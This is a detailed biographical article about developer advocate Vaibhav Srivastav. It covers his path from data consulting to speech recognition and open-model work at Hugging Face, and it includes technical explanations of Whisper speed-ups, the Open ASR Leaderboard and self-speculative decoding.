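# Vaibhav "VB" Srivastav: a career in speech technology, open models and developer advocacy

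## From data consulting in India to speech research in Stuttgart, 2014 to 2022

Vaibhav Srivastav, who goes by VB and posts online as @reach_vb, is a developer advocate from Delhi who specialises in speech technology and open AI models. He works at OpenAI on developer experience for Codex, its coding agent. AI Engineer's *Vaibhav Srivastav*, a speaker page for a 2026 conference, lists his previous job as head of developer experience and community at Hugging Face, where he spent about three years. Before that he analysed data in India, first as a freelancer and then as a consultant at Deloitte. In 2020 he moved to Germany, where he studied computational linguistics at the University of Stuttgart.

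The company Hugging Face runs the Hugging Face Hub, a website where developers publish and download AI models, datasets and small demonstration apps. A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. If the developer lets others download the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it and train it further on their own data. The term covers only the weights, and many developers of open-weight models do not release their training data and code.

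A developer advocate helps outside programmers use a company's tools and passes their complaints on to its engineers. In Google I/O's *Romin Irani*, Google describes its advocate's work as helping customers and the developer community learn Google Cloud and succeed with it. In practice, advocates give talks, write tutorials and sample code, and answer a lot of questions in public. Srivastav was doing most of this alongside his other work well before he had the job title.

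Two speech tasks recur throughout his later career. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and text-to-speech (TTS) generates spoken audio from text. According to van Hessen's short account in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, ASR software computes the best-fitting text for every 30 milliseconds of sound.

### Analytics and consulting in India

Most of the information about Srivastav's early career comes from him. His timeline in *About*, the biography on his personal website, begins in 2014 with marketing and sales-funnel analysis for Microsoft's Lumia phone campaigns in India. (A sales funnel is the series of steps between seeing an advert and buying, and the analyst counts how many people drop out at each.) He does not name an employer. In 2016 he went freelance, analysing and charting data for print and social media agencies. Revenue reached the middle five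 figures, in a currency he does not specify, before he closed the business in mid-2017.

Stackforce's *Vaibhav Srivastav*, a profile on a third-party site, has more dates, but it lists him as CEO, which nothing in his job history supports. Still, its summary repeats his 2022 conference biography almost word for word, and one of its later job titles is "gpu poor intern", a joke that Srivastav probably wrote himself. The entries probably come from a profile he wrote, so they don't independently confirm his account.

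| Period | Post, as Stackforce lists it | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 2016 to Jun 2017 | Freelance data science consultant | Social media analytics for a news aggregator; a chatbot for a telecom client; a classifier for Facebook and Twitter feeds |
| Jun to Sep 2016 | AnalytixLabs, data science consultant | A classifier that sorts consumer reviews by sentiment |
| Dec 2016 to Mar 2017 | EY, advisory analyst | Checks of transactions and accounts for fraud and risk |
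| Jun to Oct 2017 | Certus+ Labs, machine learning analyst | A classifier that rates how true an article is; email analytics |
| Oct 2017 to Oct 2020 | Deloitte, business analyst, then data scientist | No description |
| Nov 2020 to Aug 2022 | Deloitte, working student | No description |

This fits the shorter summary in EuroPython's *Vaibhav Srivastav* (2022), where he says his work for Indian startups included social media dashboards, chatbots, recommendation engines (software that picks items a user may like) and forecasting models. He has also called himself a former tax analyst. No entry has that title, and the closest match is his three months at the accounting firm EY.

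Much of the machine learning in these jobs involved sorting text. In *Technology Guild Program*, an interview Deloitte published in September 2020, Srivastav traced his interest in AI to a news agency that could not sort its articles into categories at scale. The results he reports are hard to judge. For example, he says the Certus+ classifier reached 85% accuracy, but he does not say which articles it was tested on or how often a crude guess would have been right.

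At Deloitte, he helped large technology companies make sense of their data warehouses, the central stores of records from a company's separate systems, and move them to Google Cloud so that AI projects could start sooner. In his spare time, he was also a specialist adviser on Google Cloud, helping to design systems that could grow with demand and keep running when a part failed. In his own timeline, he sums up the Deloitte years as 12 countries and more than $3 million of "impact", without explaining what the money measures.

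The interview has more detail about his teaching. Srivastav had reached the highest rank, "Guru", in Deloitte's internal training programme, the Artificial Intelligence Guild. He had taught four groups of colleagues at a five-day bootcamp covering regression in Python, image recognition and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. He was also teaching a longer practical course on NLP, which went from handling text in Python to building recommendation systems and language models. In its office hours, the class discussed research papers from large technology companies. In February 2020 he travelled to the Philippines to give a talk and a workshop on NLP at a Python conference. He told Deloitte that teaching was the best way to learn something, and he took that approach to speech a year later.

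Srivastav's timeline lists "Deloitte US-India", but The Org's *Vaibhav Srivastav*, a third-party profile, places his consulting work at Deloitte Deutschland, the German firm. The 2020 interview supports his version, since Deloitte described him there as a consultant in the Delhi office of Deloitte Consulting LLP with more than two years' service. Stackforce, another third-party profile, also lists every Deloitte post under the German firm, but the last is a working-student job, a kind of part-time post that German employers offer to people enrolled on a degree. If that entry is right, he worked for Deloitte first in India and then in Germany, and the profiles probably list his years in India under the German firm by mistake.

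None of these jobs was in speech. His own biographies and the profiles on Stackforce and The Org list no post as a speech engineer before Hugging Face, and as late as September 2020 the subjects he described teaching were text, images and regression. He was a data scientist and consultant who knew NLP, and he took up speech during his graduate study.

### Stuttgart and the turn to speech

reach_vb gives the reason for the 2020 move to Germany as research on NLP and speech. Stuttgart was a sensible place for it. The university's computational linguists share an institute with a Digital Phonetics department, where, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Departments of the IMS*, Ngoc Thang Vu leads work on speech recognition and dialogue systems and Antje Schweitzer works on speech synthesis. Srivastav's biographies do not name a supervisor or a thesis. In 2022 he described his research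 only broadly, as methods from speech, language and vision for getting value out of unstructured data, meaning recordings, free text and images as opposed to neat tables.

Whether he finished the degree is unclear. He called himself a master's candidate in 2022, and EuroPython's *Vaibhav Srivastav* (2023) still describes him as a student researcher at Stuttgart, though he was already working for Hugging Face. The Org lists a Master of Science in computational linguistics, and Stackforce dates his studies from November 2020 to July 2023. Both also list a bachelor's degree in computer science engineering from The NorthCap University in India. The two sites probably drew on the same profile, which would make them a single unconfirmed source for both degrees. A university record or a thesis would settle the question.

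The earliest dated record of Srivastav working on speech comes from Hugging Face's public *ML for Audio Study Group*. The forum thread for its opening session on 14 December has answers signed "VB". The thread shows no year, but he promised more for "next Tuesday", and 14 December was a Tuesday in 2021, which puts the session about a year into his time at Stuttgart.

When participants asked how a recogniser handles sounds of different lengths, Srivastav introduced connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a standard technique. A transcript shows which letters occur in a recording but not when. With CTC, the software cuts the audio into short frames, which he put at 10 milliseconds for English, and the model outputs one character for each. A drawn-out vowel fills more frames, so its character repeats, and a second step merges runs of the same character. The model can also output a blank,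 which keeps double letters from being merged. For the word "hello" it might produce "hhe_ll_loo"; merging the repeats gives "he_l_lo", and deleting the blanks gives "hello".

A week later, he and Omar Sanseviero answered practical questions in the speech recognition thread of Hugging Face's *ML for Audio Study Group*. When someone asked about running audio models on Android phones, they suggested converting the model to a format made for small devices and quantising it, which means storing its parameters at lower precision to gain speed with a small loss of quality. Running models on users' own hardware later became part of Srivastav's job. Another participant asked about Indian languages, and they suggested filtering the Hub by task and language, which turned up six models for Hindi speech recognition.

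### The 2022 tutorials

In the summer of 2022 Srivastav took this material to two European conferences for Python programmers. *Build with Audio* (Srivastav, 2022) describes a three-hour session planned for EuroPython. Participants would first load, edit and plot audio, then build and deploy a speech recogniser, and then build a classifier that assigns recordings to categories. The abstract also listed speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. Participants would run code before hearing the theory. They would use Hugging Face's libraries, the speech toolkit SpeechBrain, the general machine learning library PyTorch, and the sound analysis library Librosa.

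Srivastav gave a version for scientists, *Introduction to Audio & Speech Recognition*, at EuroSciPy on 29 August. He used nearly the same description, but the session was only 90 minutes long according to *Vaibhav Srivastav*, his speaker page on pretalx, the conference's scheduling system, so he must have cut material or covered it very quickly.

Participants could build a speech recogniser in an afternoon because they started from Wav2Vec 2.0 or HuBERT, two models that had already learned a good deal about speech before being trained on any transcripts. Srivastav drew a broader conclusion, writing that speech had reached the same tipping point as text processing in 2017, before the transformer took over. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, that year. He added that developers had once needed large amounts of data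 but now needed a ten-minute snippet.

The older way to train a speech recogniser was to give it recordings that people had transcribed by hand. Transcription is slow and expensive, and many languages have few transcribed recordings. Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the training program hides stretches of audio in a large amount of untranscribed speech, and the model learns the regularities of speech by using the surrounding sound to predict what belongs in the gaps. In the second, fine-tuning, a developer trains the model a little further on a small set of transcribed recordings, so that it learns to match letters to sound patterns it can already tell apart. Srivastav and Sanseviero had recommended this approach to a study group member who had little audio in the language they cared about.

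Text processing had changed in the same way in the years after 2017, when developers stopped training a separate model for each task and began to fine-tune large pretrained ones, so the comparison is a good one as far as the mechanism goes. The ten-minute figure needs more caution, because it covers only the transcribed speech, and the pretraining takes thousands of hours of audio. Srivastav cites no experiment for the figure and does not say how many errors a recogniser makes after so little fine-tuning. He had been more careful in the study group, where he wrote that the method "tends to give good results" with little data and, on dialects, that no architecture is perfect.

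### Volunteer work and the Fellow title

Srivastav lists volunteer work for Hugging Face, EuroPython, Python conferences across Asia and the Pacific, Google Cloud's Delhi community and Facebook Developer Circles, a network of local programmers' groups. He dates it only to "the past three years". Counting back from his 2023 EuroPython biography puts the start around 2020, but the same sentence appears unchanged in FOSDEM's *VB* (2025), a speaker page for an open-source conference in Brussels, so the date is uncertain. The audio study group is the best documented part of this work. It became a monthly event, and Hugging Face's *Hugging Events* list links to Srivastav's own code repository for it. He says he cultivated the group, which leaves open who founded it.

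He also writes that Hugging Face made him a Fellow for his advocacy work. The title honours outside contributors, and Hugging Face's *Hugging Fellows One Pager* thanks new Fellows for their open-source work and offers to support more of it. His fellowship is hard to confirm because the programme's *README* lists 17 current Fellows and one former Fellow, but not him. He may be missing from the current Fellows because Hugging Face had hired him by early 2023 and, according to the *README*, people the company hires no longer count as Fellows. The list of former Fellows could be incomplete.

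If Srivastav was a Fellow, it was most likely for part of the six months between May and November 2022, around the time of the two tutorials. Hugging Face announced the programme on 17 May, according to an article listing on the profile page of a Hugging Face user, JayemG, and Srivastav started at the company as an intern in November, according to Stackforce.

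## Speech tools, teaching and evaluation at Hugging Face

Srivastav joined Hugging Face in the last months of 2022. At the end of August, his EuroSciPy speaker page listed the University of Stuttgart as his only affiliation. His Stackforce profile gives November as his start date, and by December he was one of the Hugging Face employees behind a speech recognition event with Lambda, a company that rents out computing power. He seems to have begun the job in Germany. *I don't know where I'm at right now*, an early version of his online biography, describes him as a Hugging Face advocate living there, and the timeline on his website dates his move to France to 2023.

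### The Whisper event and the audio course

The event ran from 5 to 19 December 2022 and aimed to adapt Whisper to as many languages as possible, with a target of at least 70. OpenAI had released Whisper, a family of open-weight speech recognisers, that September. Wav2Vec 2.0 learns mostly from untranscribed speech, but OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts. Whisper could handle many languages from the start, but in Weights & Biases' *Fine Tuning Whisper for Low Resource Dravidian Languages*, a participant listed poor results in languages with little training data among its weaknesses.

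Participants picked a language and any training data they liked. Hugging Face supplied the training scripts. Lambda offered 100 free hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and estimated that this was enough for five to ten training runs. The organisers then scored the models for each language on the same test recordings from Common Voice 11, a public collection.

Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the software substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "send the report by noon on Friday" and the software writes "send a report by noon Friday", it has substituted one word and deleted another, so the WER is 2 out of 7, or 29%. One of the Marathi models in Hugging Face's collection of winning models reached 13.64%, or about one error for every seven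 words. Judging how much the fine-tuning helped requires comparing that figure with Whisper's score on the same recordings before the event.

Srivastav helped organise Hugging Face's *Whisper Fine-Tuning Event*. Lambda credits him and five Hugging Face colleagues with major contributions to its announcement, and the event's organisation page has only three members: Srivastav; Omar Sanseviero, who had run the audio study group with him; and Sanchit Gandhi, a speech research engineer who gave the introductory talk.

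Srivastav's next teaching project was a free online course on using transformers for audio, which covered many of the same topics as his 2022 tutorials at greater length. He was on the course team with Gandhi, Matthijs Hollemans and Maria Khalusova, Hugging Face's documentation and course lead. Hugging Face opened the course's code repository on 28 February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *The Hugging Face Course on Transformers for Audio*, and the repository's readme links to versions in seven other languages. The readme's author entry for the English original is blank, so it is unclear which units Srivastav wrote.

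### Insanely Fast Whisper

In October 2023 Srivastav published Insanely Fast Whisper, a page of instructions for transcribing long recordings quickly that soon became a command-line tool. Its headline result was transcribing 150 minutes of audio in 98 seconds. Speech engineers express speed as the inverse real-time factor (RTFx), the duration of the audio divided by the time taken to transcribe it, which is about 92 for this result. With ordinary settings the same job took 31 minutes and 1 second, an RTFx of about 5, so the advertised gain is 19-fold.

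Srivastav got this result by changing how the GPU runs Whisper, without retraining the model. Whisper takes in at most 30 seconds of audio at a time, so the software has to cut a long recording into chunks. Transcribing them one after another leaves much of the GPU idle, so the tool processes 24 at once, which reduces roughly 300 rounds of work to 13. It also stores the model's parameters at half precision, with 16 bits per number instead of 32, so the GPU has half as much data to move and more memory free for large batches.

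The last change is to attention, the operation in which a transformer weighs each part of its input against the others. Standard attention code writes a large table of intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. Flash Attention 2 works through that table in small blocks that fit in the much faster memory on the processor. The calculation is the same, but the GPU spends far less time waiting for data.

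Srivastav's *Insanely Fast Whisper* (2023), an early copy of the instructions, gives timings for most of these steps. The last row below comes from a later release, and the RTFx values are calculated from the stated 150 minutes.

| Settings | Time | RTFx |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, one chunk at a time | 31 min 1 s | 4.8 |
| 32-bit, batches of 8 | 13 min 19 s | 11 |
| 16-bit, batches of 16 | 6 min 13 s | 24 |
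| 16-bit, batches of 16, BetterTransformer | 5 min 42 s | 26 |
| 16-bit, batches of 24, BetterTransformer | 5 min 2 s | 30 |
| 16-bit, batches of 24, Flash Attention 2 | 1 min 38 s | 92 |

Batching alone more than doubled the speed. Half precision and larger batches together doubled it again, and because Srivastav changed both at once, their separate effects are unknown. BetterTransformer, an older set of faster attention routines, saved about half a minute. Storing the parameters in only 4 bits made things worse: with batches of 24 the job took 8 minutes and 35 seconds. (The test recording, a podcast interview with OpenAI's Sam Altman, actually lasts 2 hours and 24 minutes, so every RTFx in the table is about 4% too high. The ratios between them do not change.)

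The hardware is a bigger problem for the 19-fold figure. In version 0.0.3 of the tool, the 31-minute baseline comes from running Whisper Large v2 on a T4, a modest GPU that Google offers for free. In version 0.0.8, the same time appears under a heading for an A100, along with four other old timings, all identical to the second. A later copy by another developer, turian, in *Insanely Fast Whisper, with video transcription*, labels the baseline as Whisper Large v3. A different GPU and model would not give the same times, so the old rows are most likely T4 results under a new heading.

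If so, part of the 19-fold gain comes from using a more expensive GPU. The sixfold gain on the T4 alone, from about 31 minutes to 5, is the safer figure. The 98 seconds is still plausible. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, later measured an RTFx of 69 for Whisper Large v3 on long recordings with an A100, without tuning for this one job. Running the 32-bit baseline on an A100 would show how much the settings contribute.

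The timings also come without word error rates, so they do not show whether the extra speed reduced accuracy. The comparison with Faster Whisper, a rival program that took 9 minutes and 23 seconds, is a bit unfair because the table lists no batching for it.

Other people wrote most of the underlying code. The tool calls Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library for running and training models. Srivastav thanks four colleagues for maintaining Whisper in that library and Patrick Arminio for helping him build the command-line version. His contribution was to find a good combination of existing options, time it and package it so that a user could type one command, although Flash Attention 2 was off by default.

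The project had 12,400 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) by April 2026, according to Star History's *Vaibhavs10/insanely-fast-whisper* (2026). A hosted version under his name, *Incredibly Fast Whisper*, has been run 14.4 million times.

### Speech synthesis and research toolkits

Srivastav also worked on speech generation, and in 2024 he, Yoach Lacombe and Gandhi released Parler-TTS, a family of text-to-speech models. The user supplies the sentence to speak and a description of the voice, for example a woman talking at moderate speed in a very clear recording. The description can set pitch, speaking rate, echo and background noise. Many voices can fit the same description, so the speaker may change from one sentence to the next. The team therefore also trained the model on 34 named speakers, and a user who includes "Jon" in the description should get the same voice each time.

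Hugging Face's *Parler-TTS Mini v1* describes the project as a reproduction of work by Dan Lyth of Stability AI and Simon King of the University of Edinburgh. Recordings rarely come with descriptions of the speaker's voice, so Lyth and King used software to write them. The Hugging Face team built its own scripts for labelling speech, trained the Mini model on 45,000 hours of audio, and released the datasets, labelling scripts and training code along with the weights. Other researchers could therefore retrain the model from scratch or inspect its training data, which would be impossible with the weights alone. Lacombe is listed first in the project's citation and Srivastav second, with no description of what each contributed.

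Word error rate can measure whether synthetic speech is intelligible, but not whether it sounds natural. TTS Arena is a website that addresses this by having visitors listen to two anonymous voices reading the same text and vote for the better one. Srivastav's Hugging Face profile lists a February 2024 article about it.

He contributed to two academic speech projects in the same year. ESPnet is a research toolkit that covers an unusually wide range of speech tasks, but its users have to work through long chains of command-line scripts. *ESPnet-EZ* (Someki, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gave it an interface written entirely in Python, and in the paper's example, fine-tuning a speech model took 2.7 times less new code. Twenty-one students who already knew ESPnet commented on the new interface, and they generally found it easier and more familiar, though some thought it harder to customise. Srivastav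 was the only author from outside Carnegie Mellon University. His place in the author list doesn't indicate how much he contributed, because everyone after the first two is listed alphabetically.

*Lina-Speech* (Lemerle, Obin and colleagues, 2024) presents a text-to-speech model whose memory use stays constant regardless of audio length. Given 3 to 15 minutes of recordings, the model adapts to a new voice in under 20 seconds on average. Théodor Lemerle was the main contributor, and Srivastav was the last of five authors.

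### The Open ASR Leaderboard

In September 2023 Hugging Face launched the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public website that ranks speech recognisers by their results on the same recordings. Developers usually publish their own scores, but these are hard to compare because developers choose different test sets and rules for counting errors. As of 27 March 2026 the leaderboard covered 86 systems from 26 organisations across 12 datasets. Srivastav and Steven Zheng share first authorship of the paper about the leaderboard and are listed as equal contributors. Srivastav did the work at Hugging Face, although the paper's March 2026 version gives his affiliation as OpenAI.

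To add a model, a developer submits a script that runs it on the test recordings, along with the scores they got. Hugging Face reruns the script on its own machine before publishing anything. Outside contributors had added 56 models this way by March 2026. The site has separate rankings for English recordings under 30 seconds, longer English recordings, and five other European languages. Bezzam, Banga and colleagues later added test sets for Hindi and Indian English (*The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*).

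The leaderboard's software normalises the text before computing WER. It converts the text to lower case, removes punctuation and filler words such as "um", turns number words into digits, and changes British spellings to American ones. Without this step, comparing "Um, the colour is grey." with "the color is gray" would count several errors, even though both are good transcripts.

This stops systems from losing points over style, but it also gives them no credit for punctuating well, which matters a lot to anyone reading the transcript. The audio course's reading list, Hugging Face's *Supplemental reading and resources*, recommends a paper that introduced a benchmark called ESB and argues for scoring the text as written, with capitals and punctuation. Judging by the name of the data files, the leaderboard took its short English test sets from ESB but did not adopt its scoring rule.

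The main ranking orders systems by their average WER on eight test sets, which include audiobooks, business meetings, TED talks and speeches in the European Parliament. Each set has the same weight, so 3 hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings. To measure speed, Srivastav and colleagues ran every downloadable model on the same type of A100. Their RTFx figures are good for comparing models, but a user with different hardware will get different numbers. Paid online services have no RTFx because upload times and other factors would distort it, according to The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*.

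| System | Weights | WER, short English | RTFx, short English | WER, long English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Open | 5.42% | 525 | 9.73% |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | Closed | 5.47% | – | – |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Closed | 5.83% | – | 7.32% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Open | 6.05% | 3,390 | – |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Open | 7.44% | 146 | 11.2% |
| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC Large | Open | 8.96% | 6,400 | – |

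The most accurate models are not the fastest. Cohere Transcribe makes about 54 errors per 1,000 words and needs seven seconds to transcribe an hour of audio. Parakeet makes about 60 errors but needs only about one second. A company with a huge archive of calls may accept six extra errors per 1,000 words to cut computing time by more than 80%, but someone transcribing a single interview wouldn't notice the difference in speed.

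The trade-off comes mostly from the decoder, the part of the model that turns processed sound into text. Cohere's decoder is a transformer that writes one piece of a word at a time, because each piece depends on the ones before it. A CTC decoder, the kind Srivastav explained to the study group in 2021, labels all the audio frames at once. This makes it extremely fast, but it cannot use the words it has already written to choose the next one. Parakeet's decoder, a token-and-duration transducer (TDT), falls between the two. It predicts each piece of text together with the number of frames it lasts, then skips ahead by that many frames.

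Open and closed systems perform almost equally well on short English recordings. On long ones, the four best systems are all closed, and ElevenLabs Scribe v2 makes about a quarter fewer errors than Cohere Transcribe, the best open model. Srivastav and colleagues say the reasons are unknown but suggest that the companies may have tuned their systems for particular kinds of recording. How a system splits long audio could also matter. Outsiders cannot check either explanation without access to the closed systems. Google's Chirp is also closed but scored 13.0%, behind several free models.

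### How far to trust the rankings

In November 2025, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) reported an average WER of 6.43% for Whisper Large v3 on long recordings. By March 2026, the figure for the same model was 11.2%, most likely because the leaderboard had grown from 11 datasets to 12 with the addition of CORAAL, 159 hours of interviews with speakers of African American English. Whisper's lead over NVIDIA's much faster Parakeet CTC 1.1B also grew, from 0.25 percentage points to 1.7, so it was no longer reasonable to conclude, as it had been in November, that the faster model was almost as accurate.

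A second worry is test-set contamination, in which a model trained on the test recordings gets an inflated score. The leaderboard's datasets are public, so a developer could train on them deliberately or by accident, and Srivastav and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out. They have two partial safeguards, neither very strong. Each ranking uses several datasets, so a suspiciously good score on one stands out, but a model trained on all of them would not stand out on any single one. Each ranking also includes at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it, but a company could ignore the licence.

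The paper suggests private test sets as a further step, and Hugging Face added some in May 2026, after Srivastav had left. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes about 30 hours of English recordings from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. Developers cannot download the recordings, and Hugging Face does not publish scores for each set, so it is harder to tune a model to them. But the speech researcher Wei Chu objected that both companies sell training data to developers of speech recognisers. Hugging Face replied that it leaves the private sets out of the default ranking for this reason. It has also asked the companies not to sell these recordings, though it concedes that similar data from the same supplier could still help a model.

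Even with clean data, a small difference between two averages may mean little. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper about claims to "state-of-the-art" results, re-examined ten leaderboards, including this one as it stood on 30 October 2025. Oh took the 20 models with the best averages on short English recordings, which makes 190 possible pairs, and put the better model in each pair through three checks:

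- **Size.** Its average lead had to exceed 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across the datasets.
- **Consistency.** It had to win on more than 60% of the datasets. With eight datasets, that means at least five.
- **Stability.** Its lead had to survive the removal of up to 20% of the datasets, which here means any single one.

In 87 of the 190 pairs (45.79%), the better model failed at least one check. In about a third of the pairs, it did not win on enough datasets, and in about a third, removing one dataset could erase or reverse its lead. A standard significance test found a reliable difference in only 9% of pairs, although with eight datasets such a test will miss many real differences.

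The leaderboard had the fourth-lowest failure rate of the ten, compared with 75% for one set of time-series forecasts. Oh objects to people treating first place on average as proof of general superiority, and does not criticise the leaderboard's design. The checks were done before Cohere Transcribe took first place, so they do not show whether its lead of 0.05 percentage points over Zoom's system is reliable. Oh suggests that leaderboards use results they already have to publish win rates or confidence intervals next to the averages.

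## Open language models, team leadership and the move to OpenAI

Srivastav's job at Hugging Face expanded from speech to language models and software that runs on users' own machines, and he began to lead teams. His February 2025 FOSDEM biography described him as head of the company's Advocacy and On-Device teams, but PyCon Italia's programme for the same year calls him a machine learning developer advocate covering text, audio and on-device work. The two biographies share most of their sentences, so he may have sent the Italian organisers an older version. His undated profile on Sessionize, where conference speakers describe themselves, gives his last title at Hugging Face as Head of Developer Experience and Community. None of these pages gives the size of his teams or the date of a promotion.

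### Getting a model onto a laptop

On-device, or local, AI runs a model on the user's own computer or phone rather than on a provider's servers. The user's data can stay on the device, and the model works without an internet connection. The main constraint is memory, because the device has to hold the model's parameters while the model runs.

Srivastav gave a 35-minute talk on the subject at FOSDEM on 2 February 2025. His abstract for the PyCon Italia version, *Hugging Face ecosystem for Local AI/ ML* (Srivastav, 2025), is about how local AI programs build on Hugging Face's software. Usually, a developer first uploads a model's weights to the Hub in safetensors, a file format for storing parameters. The developer also uploads a description of the model's layers and a tokenizer, which splits text into the words and word fragments (tokens) that the model processes. The Transformers library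 can run the model from these files, but it needs Python and a good deal of supporting software.

To run a model on a laptop, someone usually converts its files to GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and settings together. They normally also quantise the weights, often from 16 bits per number to 4. The user then opens the GGUF file with llama.cpp, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes as a C and C++ program that runs quantised models without Python.

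Each program also needs code for the exact sequence of calculations that uses the weights. When an AI company changes its model's design, somebody has to write that code separately for Transformers, llama.cpp and every other program that people use. A small mistake in one version can make the model's answers worse without producing an error message.

Srivastav promised to discuss the "pain points and joys" of this arrangement, and said he wanted to start a conversation about what support would make local AI more feasible. The abstract does not list the pain points, but repeated porting is likely one of them. He also listed llama.cpp among the libraries Hugging Face creates, although Georgi Gerganov started it as an independent project and Hugging Face engineers contributed to it.

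### Small models

Another way to fit a model on a laptop is to train a small one. Srivastav is a co-author of two papers about this, though not a lead author of either. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov et al., 2025) describes a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. He is tenth of the paper's 22 authors, and four others are credited with equal contribution.

A small model has less room to store what it learns, so the team put most of its effort into choosing the training text. They trained test models on different collections under identical conditions and compared the scores. Web pages that a classifier had picked for educational value gave better results on school-style questions, while a collection with more conversational text did better on everyday common sense. A 60/40 mix of the two got most of the benefit of both.

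Existing collections of mathematical text were too small and contained too many advanced academic papers, so the team built its own from pages with step-by-step reasoning. In a test of continued training, replacing an existing collection with the best part of the new one doubled the score on one set of maths problems and multiplied it by six on a harder set. The final training run used about 11 trillion tokens and $250,000 of computing time. That was too expensive to repeat, so the team adjusted the mix of training data during the run whenever the scores showed a weakness.

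*SmolVLM* (Marafioti, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to models that also take in images and video. Srivastav is eleventh of 17 authors. A single image of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 1,024 tokens. The team reduced this number by combining each block of neighbouring image tokens into one longer token. With blocks of four by four, 1,024 tokens become 64. This loses some detail about where things are in the image, which matters for tasks such as reading text, but the smaller models still did better with the heavier compression.

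The smallest SmolVLM has 256 million parameters and runs in less than 1 GB of GPU memory. It beat Idefics-80B, a model 300 times larger that Hugging Face had released 18 months earlier. The result reflects the field's rapid progress as much as the strength of small models, since a newer 80-billion-parameter model would have been harder to beat. Neither paper specifies what Srivastav did.

### A launch day: gpt-oss

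His part is clearer in Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), published on 5 August, the day OpenAI released the models. He is listed first of 12 names, as reach-vb. According to the post, however, the byline covers the people who wrote it and does not measure work on the project. The post also thanks dozens of colleagues for the engineering.

The two gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models in six years, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*. Despite the title of the Hugging Face post, OpenAI did not release the training data or training code.

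The smaller gpt-oss model has 21 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights alone would take 42 GB of memory, and the reported total is about 48 GB. OpenAI released most of the weights in a 4-bit format, which reduces the requirement to 16 GB, an amount many gaming graphics cards have. The larger model, with 117 billion parameters, fits on one 80 GB data-centre GPU.

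Both models are mixtures of experts, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may use different experts.

The 16 GB figure holds only if the GPU and the installed libraries support the 4-bit format. Otherwise, Transformers unpacks the weights to 16 bits, which triples the memory requirement. Someone with a suitable card could run out of memory because one package is missing, so the post includes installation commands and a summary of which speed-ups work on which hardware. It also has sample code for hosted services, Transformers, llama.cpp and the server program vLLM. With llama.cpp, two commands install the program and start a private chat server on the user's machine.

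Much of the rest covers formatting, where developers can make mistakes without noticing. The gpt-oss models write their reasoning in one channel and the answer for the user in another, and an app should normally show only the answer. They also use a system message for fixed information such as the date, and a separate developer message for the app's instructions. With most other models, the instructions go in the system message. Hugging Face therefore wrote its template to move anything labelled "system" into the developer message, so that existing apps would keep working.

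Developers could also check their own installation against published test scores. The smaller model should get about 69.5% on a test of following instructions and 63.3%, give or take 8.9 points, on a maths competition. That margin is wide because the competition has only 30 questions, so the maths check would catch a badly broken setup but not a slightly wrong one.

Advocacy on this schedule has drawbacks. One example in the post would fail if a reader copied it, because it defines a weather function under one name and then passes the model a different name. The post is a good guide to running gpt-oss but a poor basis for deciding whether to use it, because it is also promotional. It calls the models "inspiring", takes its benchmark comparison from OpenAI, and points readers to Hugging Face's paid hosting and its partners at Microsoft and Dell.

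### Self-speculative decoding

Srivastav also wrote about self-speculative decoding, a technique for making models faster, according to AI Engineer's speaker page. The method came from Meta researchers Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in the paper *LayerSkip*. Hugging Face added it to Transformers and published a post about it in November 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *LayerSkip*.

A language model normally writes one token at a time. For each token, the processor runs every layer of the network and has to fetch all the weights from memory. Fetching them takes longer than the arithmetic, so the processor can check several tokens in one pass in about the time it needs to write one. Speculative decoding uses this by having a small, fast model draft a few tokens, which the large model then checks together. However, the small model takes up extra memory, and the developer has to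 find one that works well with the large model.

In self-speculative decoding, the early layers of the large model do the drafting. Suppose a model has 32 layers and drafts with the first 8. The text so far is "The meeting starts at", and the early layers draft four tokens:

| Position | Early layers draft | Full model would write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nine | nine | Accept |
| 2 | on | on | Accept |
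| 3 | Monday | Monday | Accept |
| 4 | evening | morning | Replace with "morning" |

The model has kept the first 8 layers' results for each position, so it only has to run the other 24 layers, once, over all four positions. The first three drafts match what the full model would have written. The fourth does not, so the model replaces it with its own choice, which the check has already produced. The cycle yields four tokens, "nine on Monday morning", and the next cycle starts from there. If the model always picks its most likely token, the final text is the same as it would be without drafting.

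Drafting took four passes through 8 layers and checking took one pass through 24, for a total of 56 layer-steps. Generating the four tokens the ordinary way would take 128, so this cycle is about 2.3 times as fast, if checking four positions takes no longer than checking one. The speedup depends on how many of the early layers' drafts are accepted. With only the first accepted, the cycle would yield two tokens in 56 layer-steps, compared with 64 the ordinary way. With none accepted, it would be slower than ordinary generation.

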